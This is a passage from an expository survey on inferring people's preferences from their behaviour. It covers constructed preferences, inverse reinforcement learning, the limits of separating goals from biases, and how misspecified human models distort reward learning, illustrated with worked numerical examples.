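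To test their method, Kobayashi and Lucia simulated choices using two utility functions. With $0 fixed at 0 and $30 at 1, one function gave $10 a utility of 0.40 and $20 a utility of 0.65. The other gave them 0.45 and 0.60. The table compares a sure $10 with different chances of winning $20.

| Chance of $20 | Gamble's value under the first function ($10 is worth 0.40) | Gamble's value under the second function ($10 is worth 0.45) | Ranking |
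| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.325 | 0.30 | $10 above the gamble |
| 70% | 0.455 | 0.42 | None |
| 90% | 0.585 | 0.54 | The gamble above $10 |

The gamble ranks higher when the chance of winning is above 75% and lower when it is below about 62%. Between these values, the set makes no prediction. In the simulation, the average estimates of both functions were within 0.02 of the true values. The simulated choices followed the fitted model, as in any parameter recovery test, so the result does not show that real people have such sets of functions.

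Some robust rankings can't be represented by any set of utility functions. If every function ranks A above B and B above C, every function must also rank A above C, but Bernheim and Rangel's criterion doesn't guarantee this. A person might never choose B when A is available and never choose C when B is available, but still choose C over A in one frame when B is absent.

### Preferences constructed during the choice

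Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, using methods that depend on the task. To price a bet, for example, a person may start from the prize and adjust downwards, but when choosing between two bets she may look for a reason to favour one. If she has no stored value for either bet, her price and her choice can conflict without either being a false report of what she prefers. Stewart, Reimers and Harris took a strong position of this kind, concluding that there is no stable mapping from amounts of money to their subjective values.

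When students revised their retirement choices, they said in about 46% of revisions that they had made a mistake when they first chose, and in another 38% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer to mean that deliberation helped students understand their preferences, but it could equally mean that the questions helped to create those preferences.

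Even if people construct preferences on the spot, using the same method on the same question will tend to give them the same answer, which can explain some of the stability in their choices. This fits Loomes and Pogrebna's finding that people's stated values agreed with one another but not with their choices.

Agreement between different displays is harder to explain. Before they saw any of their contradictions, the returning students had avoided 77.6% of the possible inconsistencies between displays, while random answers would have avoided about half. Something must have led them to similar answers across displays, whether a stable preference or a simple method that worked in several of them.

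Slovic claimed only that people often construct preferences. This is more plausible than claiming they always do, but harder to test unless it predicts which preferences will be stable. Forsgren found a contrast between everyday things and hard-to-compare gambles, which suggests one possible dividing line. A person may know whether she likes a particular sweet but have to work out how much a 25% chance of £50 is worth.

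In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized the idea that removing people's errors would reveal their true preferences. They argued that it treats a person as an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. Economists try to recover the agent's preferences by correcting for the shell. But psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists, or that its preferences would not depend on context.

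Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is. He may know everything relevant about both and reason perfectly well. His choices don't rest on a false belief, so better reasoning would not necessarily make him prefer the same food both times. An economist who calls one of the choices a mistake needs a standard from outside those choices, and there are formal limits to separating goals from errors using behaviour alone.

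Benjamin and colleagues cite a reply by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who argues that economists can usefully attribute context-independent preferences to people without claiming that these preferences exist as such. The attributed preferences can be an account of what matters most to a person, which she can accept or dispute. He accepts that this is a problem if economists can't learn about such preferences from what people do.

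The critique applies more strongly to the cafeteria than to some of the contradictions in these experiments. If a woman takes the coin-toss bet because she thinks two heads have a 50% chance, she is wrong about the odds, and correcting her requires no theory of an inner agent. If she knows the odds and still prefers the bet only when it involves coins, showing her the contradiction may lead her to choose one answer for both frames, but that would not show that she preferred that answer all along.

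## Whether behaviour alone can separate goals from biases

A researcher who shows someone their contradictory answers can ask which one they stand by. Machine-learning researchers often have only a record of what people did, such as the routes drivers took, from which they try to infer what those people wanted. Since 2000 they have proved that even a complete, noise-free record can fit many different accounts of what people wanted.

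### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a computer learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The programmer describes the task by its states (the situations that can arise), the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy specifies an action for every state, and the best policy collects the most total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

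Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem for optimal behaviour. The method is useful when people can demonstrate a task, such as scrambling an egg, but can't write down a reward for it. The largest application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

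Ng and Russell noticed that the problem always has a useless solution, which is a reward of zero for every action. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, all policies then do equally well, so any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This excludes zero, but they chose the wide margin themselves, and nothing in the behaviour shows that the person's real reward function has one.

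Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor. Most later methods assume only that people choose better actions more often, and use the logit rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). The value includes the rewards the action leads to later, and β sets how consistent the person is.

### What a rational person's behaviour leaves open

Suppose a woman takes the red bus to the beach every Sunday, though she could take the blue bus to the museum. One reward function gives her nothing for either ride, 2 for an afternoon at the beach and 1 for an afternoon at the museum. Another gives her 2 for boarding the red bus, 1 for boarding the blue bus, and nothing for what she does when she arrives. Under both, the red bus trip is worth 2 in total and the blue bus trip 1, so both explain her choice equally well.

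These reward functions differ by potential shaping. It gives each state a number, its potential Φ, and changes the reward for taking action a in state s to

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. In the example, γ is 1 and the potentials are 2 for the beach, 1 for the museum and 0 for home. Over a whole route the potentials cancel out, except for the one at the start, which is the same for every route. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), two reward functions produce the same logit policy exactly when they differ in this way.

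Perfectly optimal behaviour leaves even more possibilities open. If the woman never takes the blue bus, the museum could be worth 1.9 to her or −100. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a person who follows a logit rule reveals more about their rewards than one who always picks the best action. With β = 1, the woman would take the red bus on 73% of Sundays if the museum were worth 1, but on only 52% if it were worth 1.9. A researcher who knows β can therefore work out from her errors how much she prefers the beach. As with utility functions, choices can't separate β from the scale of the rewards, so Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) fixed the scale in advance when they studied competitive games in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*.

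Now suppose the bus company swaps the two routes. If the woman likes the beach, she should take the blue bus, but if she likes red buses, she should stay on the red one. Someone who learned her reward function before the swap could put her on the wrong bus. Watching her after the swap would show which she likes. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if actions lead to sufficiently different places in each. The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues showed that if rewards can also depend on where the action leads, behaviour in one environment may barely constrain the rewards that matter in the other. Before the swap, nobody has seen the woman ride a red bus to the museum, so that ride could have any reward.

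### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

All these results assume that the researcher knows how the person turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all her rationality and all her biases. Her policy is then

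π = p(R).

An observer who knows the policy π completely still has to split it into a planner p and a reward R. Suppose someone chooses 3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of 4,000. If she is rational and values a sum x at √x, the sure sum is worth 54.8 to her and the gamble is worth 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6. Other pairs of planner and reward lead to the same choice.

| Planner | Value of the sure 3,000 | Value of the gamble | Choice |
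| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the option with the highest expected reward | 54.8 | 50.6 | Sure 3,000 |
| Takes the option with the lowest expected reward | −54.8 | −50.6 | Sure 3,000 |
| Takes the sure 3,000 whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Sure 3,000 |

The same substitutions work for everything she will ever do. If all her rewards change sign and the planner seeks the worst outcome, the two changes cancel and her behaviour stays the same. A planner that produces π regardless of the reward is compatible with every reward function, so behaviour alone places no restriction on R. Yet the right way to help her depends heavily on which pair of planner and reward is correct. Someone who believed the middle row of the table would try to help her by losing her money, and someone who believed the bottom row would think that nothing mattered to her.

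Another pair gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, which makes her perfectly rational. For the logit rule, Rawat and Rust describe a similar solution that uses the logarithm of each action's probability as that action's reward and fits any behaviour perfectly.

A cautious helper can't avoid the problem by looking for a policy that is acceptable under every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that for any policy, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

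Researchers disagree about how to separate goals from errors even in ordinary choices. Suppose the woman takes the red bus on 73% of Sundays. One method of inverse reinforcement learning treats the other 27% as errors, in which case a helper should send her to the beach every week. Economists who use the same formula usually assume that she knows something the researcher doesn't, such as that a friend is free to meet her at the museum. Under that assumption, she chooses correctly every time, and a helper should leave the decision to her. The two assumptions imply the same probabilities for a single choice like this one.

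### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Applying the planner to the reward generates the policy, so no pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a program for the policy needs only a line or two more to produce the pair with the planner that ignores rewards, or the pair with the reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

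A sensible pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include the size of this bias for each product and each person. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may change her mind after hearing an argument. A program that reproduces one set of these judgments therefore needs information that isn't in the policy.

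Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. It could be wrong if human behaviour comes from a compact set of goals and a compact set of biases, because the shortest program for the policy might then be the sensible pair itself. Even so, the absurd pairs would be only slightly longer, because they could contain that same program and relabel its parts.

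Suppose reversing both signs adds five binary digits to the program. A standard simplicity prior, which halves the probability of an explanation for each added digit, would favour the sensible pair over its reverse by 32 to 1. A different programming language could change or reverse these odds. The two pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, so more data could not change the odds. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

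### Three explanations of one choice

The reasonable explanations of why the woman took the sure 3,000 lead to different advice, even if we set aside those that few people would propose, such as that she hates money. She may have a curved utility function, as above. She may value money linearly but give too little weight to anything short of certainty. With the weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth only about 2,430 to her. Or she may value money linearly and have misread the 4,000 as 3,400, which would make the gamble worth 2,720.

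Suppose she now owns a ticket with a 50% chance of winning 4,000 and asks what is the lowest price she should accept for it.

| Explanation of her first choice | Price she would set herself | Price to advise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curved utility (√x) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overweighted certainty, as something she cares about | 1,680 | 1,680 |
| Overweighted certainty, as a mistake | 1,680 | 2,000 |
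| Misreads 4,000 as 3,400 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

If someone offers her 1,800 for the ticket, she should sell if her utility is curved or if she truly cares about certainty. Otherwise she should keep it. More questions would rule out some explanations. For a ticket with a 20% chance of 4,000, she would ask about 160 if her utility is curved, 1,040 if she overweights certainty, and 680 if she misreads the number. But no question about gambles can show whether the overweighting is a mistake, because she would give the same answers whether she truly cares about certainty or overweights it by mistake (the two middle rows).

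The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that separating goals from biases is the hard part of inferring what people want. He imagines a researcher with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The researcher only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it far from solved.

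Christiano argues that a system that only has to match a human expert can copy her, so a more accurate model of her behaviour is always better. But a system that has to do better than the expert must know which of her actions to copy and which to correct. Predictive accuracy can't separate the two, because a perfect prediction of her behaviour includes her mistakes. He writes that the error model, which describes those mistakes, "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He expects simple error models to work in narrow tasks where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

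### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest building a minimal set of them into machines.

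Psychologists have some evidence of what people assume when they infer preferences from choices. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked participants to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular item. Someone who picks one sweet over four others probably likes it a lot, while someone who picks four sweets over one may just want more sweets. The rankings matched a model in which people choose better options more often but not always. In another experiment, participants also did not expect others to maximize utility perfectly. These results show that people reason in a similar way about simple choices, but not that their conclusions are correct. The choices also involved no systematic biases of the kind that separate the middle rows of the ticket table.

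A different kind of assumption fixes part of the reward. If the researcher knows the reward for one action in every state, how actions lead to new states, and how much the person discounts the future, the logit rule determines all the other rewards. In a study of people reading serialized fiction, for instance, researchers set the reward for quitting to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but may fail to predict what people will do when prices or rules change.

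Sometimes a researcher knows the whole reward and can learn about the person's beliefs or biases instead. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so economists have used their serves to infer how they think serve direction affects their chances. A researcher could learn a planner this way and then apply it where the goals are unknown. Rohin Shah, interviewed by Filan (2020), has tried to learn people's biases and goals together. One version of his method learns the planner from tasks with known rewards, and another starts by assuming that people are close to noisily rational. Both versions need the learned biases to carry over to other situations, but a tennis player's judgment of her serve may be a poor guide to how she plans for retirement.

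Even knowing a person's bias may not be enough to recover their goals from their behaviour. People often discount the future hyperbolically, so a one-day delay matters much more to them if it starts today than if it starts a year from now. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that the behaviour of such people generally does not reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best policy for them.

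### Speech, regret and response times

The woman could tell the researcher that she misread the number. If she also regrets her choice when she sees the correct figure, and says she would have gambled, the misreading becomes the most likely explanation. But speech and regret are behaviour too, and a planner that seeks the worst outcome could also produce false statements about what the woman wants. To use what she says, the researcher has to assume that people usually try to tell the truth about their goals and often succeed. This is milder than assuming that they choose rationally, and it excludes the most absurd pairs. It helps less when people don't know why they chose something, or when they regret a good bet only because it lost.

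*Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) presents a method that uses the probabilities people give for their choices in hypothetical situations to help estimate what they would do in real ones. The hypothetical answers can be biased, as long as they reveal the hidden traits that also drive the real choices. But the method recovers only how people would choose, and a person who would choose badly in reality may also say that she would.

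Response times add information about the strength of a preference. In the drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence about two options builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the person then chooses. Evidence builds up faster when the options differ more in value. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that the model reduces to the logit rule when researchers ignore response times, and that including them improved predictions in an experiment on sooner and later payments.

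If we place the boundaries at +½ and −½ and score each choice by the boundary it reaches, we can use the times to calculate the difference in value, which equals the average score divided by the average time. If the difference is 1, the person picks the better option in 73% of choices, with an average score of 0.23 and an average time of 0.23. If the difference is 3, she picks it in 95% of choices, with an average score of 0.45 and an average time of 0.15.

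*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies this to models that must adapt to a new person from a few examples, without further training. It proves that such a model cannot adapt to every new person from yes-or-no preferences alone, but can if it is also given response times. The result depends on the drift-diffusion model being right. *ResponseRank* (2025) likewise reports that what response times reveal about preferences depends on assumptions about noise, such as whether it is symmetrical.

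None of this shows whether a preference is a mistake. If the woman takes the sure 3,000 in half a second, certainty probably attracts her strongly, but a strong bias could make her choose as quickly as a strong taste would.

Looking inside the decision process might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, a poker player who has a very good hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. She would make the same call for either of these opposite goals. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show whether it had calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But anyone reading the code would still have to trust that a variable named after the cards represents them, and nobody has labelled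 the corresponding parts of a brain.

### More situations, and ambiguities that don't matter

Watching Alice in other games would also help, especially when she knows what Bob is holding. If she still calls when she is certain to win, she probably wants the money. People usually work out each other's goals this way, but as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, it assumes that Alice acts sensibly when she has full information. Without some such assumption, watching her in more situations doesn't help, because a planner that seeks the worst outcome can match her behaviour in all of them. The woman on the bus is easier to understand after the routes change only because the researcher assumes she is trying to get what she likes.

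A researcher may also not need to resolve every ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues ask, for each kind of data, whether the reward functions that fit the data would all lead to the same result in a given use. For instance, until the bus routes change, the woman will do the same thing on Sundays whether she likes the beach or the red bus. Rawat and Rust add that some, but not all, predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits the data. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this approach to agents whose beliefs about how the world works are also unknown, in order to find the set of actions an agent might take under new conditions, given what it has done before.

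How much a recommender needs to know about someone's preferences depends on the decision. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied people who are still finding out what they like, such as a man who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They assumed only that his average loss from not choosing his favourite shrinks towards zero. A recommender that always suggests whatever he chose last will do almost as well as he does. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much he likes the other kinds, since he may rarely watch them. If no thrillers are available, the recommender may not know what to suggest instead. It could learn this if his choices settled into a logit rule with a known β, because he would still watch the other kinds occasionally, and how often he watched each would reflect how much he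 liked it.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a similarly limited aim. A player may need to know only how an opponent would respond to each strategy, and many reward functions can imply nearly the same responses. But observing only one policy from each player can still be too little to predict those responses.

Doubling the utility of every sum would leave all the prices in the ticket table unchanged, but the ambiguity between goals and biases is rarely so harmless. Treating the woman's concern for certainty as a mistake raises the advised price from 1,680 to 2,000. If she does care about certainty, following that advice would lead her to turn down an offer of 1,800 that she would have been glad to accept.

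## Learning rewards with a wrong model of the person

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that a program can't infer what a person wants without assuming something about how she chooses. The usual assumption in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality, the field's name for the logit rule:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a)).

Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards, and β sets how consistently she picks the better action. If two actions differ in Q by 1 and β is 2, she takes the better one 88% of the time.

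The rule models mistakes as random and makes those that lose more utility less likely. But many human errors are biased in one direction.

### A £100 weekend that looks worth £186

Suppose a weekend away is worth £100 to a woman. She weights probabilities as prospect theory describes, so a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186, and she finds £18.60 for sure exactly as good as a 10% chance of the weekend. A learner, meaning the program that infers her reward function, assumes expected utility and linear money. It looks for the value V at which

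0.1 × V = 18.60, so V = £186.

If someone then offers the weekend for £150, a program acting for her would buy it, and she would lose £50.

Allowing for random error does not change the estimate of £186, because at any β above zero the model predicts that she takes the gamble half the time when both options have the same expected value. Other questions lead to different wrong estimates. She values a 50% chance of the weekend at £42.10, which implies that the weekend is worth £84, and a 90% chance at £71.20, which implies £79. With the £79 estimate, the program would not pay £90 for the weekend, and she would miss out on a gain of £10.

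### Which errors a learner tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors in the assumed model are harmless when data are unlimited. Its stricter standard requires the learned reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one. By that standard, a wrong β is the only harmless error for a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality. Choices depend only on β times the reward, so a learner that assumes half the true β infers rewards twice as large, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats a wrong β as a change of scale, provided that the rescaled reward stays within the range the learner allows.

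If the program needs only the best policy, the learner can find it from the choices of anyone who takes the best action most often in every situation, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. The woman doesn't meet even this condition, because she usually takes a 10% chance of the weekend, worth £10 on average, over £15. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no errors.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of where actions lead. The woman's weighting amounts to the second error, since she acts as if a 10% chance were an 18.6% chance. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a small error of this kind can do substantial damage. On a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 is the maximum distance,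 an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can put the learned function about 0.5 from the true one, where the two are nearly unrelated.

For example, suppose a person values the beach at 2 and the museum at 1, so she goes to the beach. She multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay, but the learner assumes 0.98. The learner could add 980 to the reward for arriving at the beach and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it one step later. At the assumed rate, these changes cancel out (980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0), so the new reward function fits her choices as well as the true one. At her real rate, they add up to 980 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −10, which lowers the value of the beach to −8. A program that used this function and her real rate to plan for her would send her to the museum.

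The theorem proves only that such a function is consistent with the data, and a learner might not choose it. A learner that kept rewards small would avoid the mistake here. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might get around their result, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward function, which is unknown.

They also proved that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward is safe against small errors in general. Two people with very weak and exactly opposite preferences both choose almost at random under the Boltzmann rule, so a tiny error in the observed behaviour of either can reverse the inferred ranking.

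### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one pessimistic result and one optimistic one. The pessimistic result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. Even if the assumed model is almost exactly right about the person in every situation, the squared error in the inferred reward can be more than half the largest possible. In the proof, the real person differs from the model only in very narrow bands around the actions in the data. Under certain rewards, she is far more likely to choose an action in one of those bands than the model predicts. The bands are too narrow to change her overall behaviour much, but they determine which reward fits the data best. Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived and unlikely in practice.

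The optimistic result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where the divergence measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, averaged over the situations she gets into. Halving the divergence halves the bound. Roughly, the condition means that an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises can't become attractive again later. Hong and colleagues show that many natural biases satisfy it but that it fails in one simple navigation problem.

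The bound is useful only if c is not too small. If the weekend is worth £100, the learner's model predicts that the woman will value a 10% chance of it at £10, but she values it at £18.60. The prediction is off by only £8.60, but the learner divides by the 10% chance to infer the weekend's value, so its estimate is off by £86. Her choices about an unlikely prize depend only weakly on the prize's value, so c is small and the bound is loose.

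To test the result with real behaviour, the researchers had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown part of the reward was the pad's position. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gradually changed the learner's model of the players from near-perfect play to this imitation. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the inferred position. This is a favourable case, because the reward had only one unknown number and the improved model was trained on the same players' games.

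Skalse and Abate object that the optimistic result assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. The guarantee therefore covers only the easier problems, where identification is already solved. Skalse and Abate also point out that a reward function with parameters close to the true ones can still completely reverse the person's preferences.

### Options the person never considered

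A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. If she effectively considered only that pack, buying it is no evidence of her taste in packaging. A learner that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger pack infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

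The researchers simulated people crossing grids with patches of lava, and measured how much reward a robot lost when it inferred their goals from the wrong menu of routes. The median loss was zero for every type of error. When the best route was on both the real and the assumed menu, the average loss was also close to zero. When the assumed menu contained every route on the real one plus a better one, the average loss was 0.23. The average rose to 2.06 when the real menu also contained routes missing from the assumed one, and in one case the loss was 24.7.

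The worst cases arose when a person had only bad routes and took the least bad one, which was the worst on the menu the learner assumed. The learner then inferred that she wanted a long walk through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed menu. This makes such a reversal less likely but doesn't prevent every error, because the mistake about the peanuts comes from assuming a menu that is too large.

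The data may also omit information that influenced the person's choice. For example, a doctor may lower a dose because a patient looks frail, but the hospital's records don't show the frailty. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods can learn misleading rewards from such records. They developed an algorithm to estimate how much unrecorded information the person might have had, and tested it on simulations and intensive-care data.

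### Building known biases into the model

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) include false beliefs and temptation in their model of the person. They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + k × delay. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6, and a meal at a vegetarian café one step further on is worth 10. Three steps before the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal for 10/5 = 2, so the person heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for 6 and the meal for 10/2 = 5, so she goes in. Someone who foresees this may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

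The program inferred a person's preferences, beliefs, discounting and randomness together, along with whether she foresaw her own temptation. In one test, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, taking a detour around a doughnut shop. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, while a version that did not model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% thought she preferred the café, which is barely distinguishable from an even split given the margin of error of 7 percentage points. The comparison shows only that the program's inferences somewhat resemble those of human observers, who may be wrong.

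In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much a bias harms inference if the learner knows about it. They simulated people with known rewards, because nobody can check an inference against a real person's true reward. The simulated people were short-sighted, overoptimistic, too confident of their control over chance, or biased in other ways. In 20 small random environments, every type of bias except one, at some strength, made behaviour reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a version of prospect theory that distorted the values of gains and losses but not probabilities.

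Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward than rational behaviour, because a rational person often does the same thing under many different rewards. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, so watching them revealed almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Observing them reduced uncertainty about the reward by about as much as eliminating two of the four possibilities.

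The woman's bias also makes some of her answers more informative. Each extra pound that the weekend is worth to her raises her price for a 10% chance of it by 18.6p, compared with 10p for someone who takes the probability at face value. If her price is off by £1 at random, a learner with the right model of her misjudges the weekend's value by £5.40. The same error from the unbiased person would lead to a £10 misjudgement. She gives a 90% chance a weight of only 0.71, so the bias makes her answers about that chance less informative.

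The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as Boltzmann rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was still much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. The same is true of the weekend, where c is the parameter of Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function:

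| The woman's weighting | Weighting the learner assumes | Inferred value of the weekend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c = 0.61 | None | £186 |
| c = 0.61 | c = 0.7 | £111 |
| c = 0.61 | c = 0.61 | £100 |
| None | c = 0.61 | £54 |

The last row shows the risk of a richer model. A woman who doesn't distort probabilities would price the 10% chance at £10. A learner that corrects for a bias she doesn't have would then undervalue her weekend by almost half.

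### Learning the biases from data

If assuming the wrong bias is dangerous, a learner might instead infer the person's biases from her behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 12 kinds of simulated people, who moved around grids containing seven squares with rewards or penalties. Some were optimal, and others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or over- or underconfident. Half of the kinds also made random errors. A neural network used 8,000 demonstrations to learn how each kind turned rewards into actions.

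The table shows the reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum. The last column shows how often each method predicted an optimal person's actions after the researchers moved the walls.

| Method | Reward, average of all 12 kinds | Reward, optimal person | Correct predictions, optimal person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 67% | 87% | 61% |
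| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Network that learns biases from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Network that learns biases and rewards together, starting from optimal behaviour | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| The same, without that starting point | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact calculation that assumes optimal behaviour | 72% | 98% | 26% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming a fixed model. But the network only approximates planning, which reduced the reward collected for the optimal person by more than 10 percentage points compared with the exact calculation. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The exact calculation is fragile, however, and collected only 9% of the reward for people who followed the Boltzmann rule with no other bias.

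The fifth row illustrates Christiano's warning about predictive accuracy. The network that started with no assumption about the person's competence predicted her actions best, yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The exact calculation predicted her actions worst but recovered her rewards almost perfectly. It predicted poorly partly because several actions were often equally good, and it could not predict which one she would take. A researcher who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would still pick the wrong one.

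### Attitudes to risk, attention and real people

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that people care only about the average reward. One early exception, *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020), aimed to recover people's rewards together with the parameters of prospect theory. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) uses a reward function to describe a person's task and a separate utility function, applied to the total reward, to describe her attitude to risk.

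Past gains can affect later choices. Someone who has gained nothing so far may take a sure €50 over a gamble that pays €150 or nothing, but choose the gamble once she has gained €1,000. A model in which her action depends only on the current situation would treat one of these choices as an error.

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the learner already knows the reward and only needs to find the utility function. Even then, demonstrations in one environment usually fit a range of utility functions, some of which mispredict what the person would do in other environments. Demonstrations in several environments narrow the range. But their model is a form of expected utility, so it would still misrepresent the woman who weights probabilities unevenly.

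A poor fit sometimes shows that a model is wrong. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver who notices only part of the road, then fitted a standard model with full attention by adjusting its rewards, discount rate and two kinds of randomness. The best-fitting model drove much more erratically than the simulated driver and sometimes failed to reach the destination, so no reward function could make up for the missing limit on attention. The £186 estimate fits the woman's answer exactly, so the fit gives no sign that the model behind it is wrong.

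Other errors fade with more data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier models of people's mistakes assumed that behaviour stays the same over time. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies demonstrators who are still learning which of several options is best. In a simulation with four options and 2,000 choices, the researchers gave the inferring program a wrong assumption about the demonstrator's initial uncertainty about one option. The resulting errors were largest early on and generally shrank as experience outweighed the demonstrator's initial beliefs. The £86 error in the example doesn't shrink this way, because the woman's weighting doesn't fade with experience.

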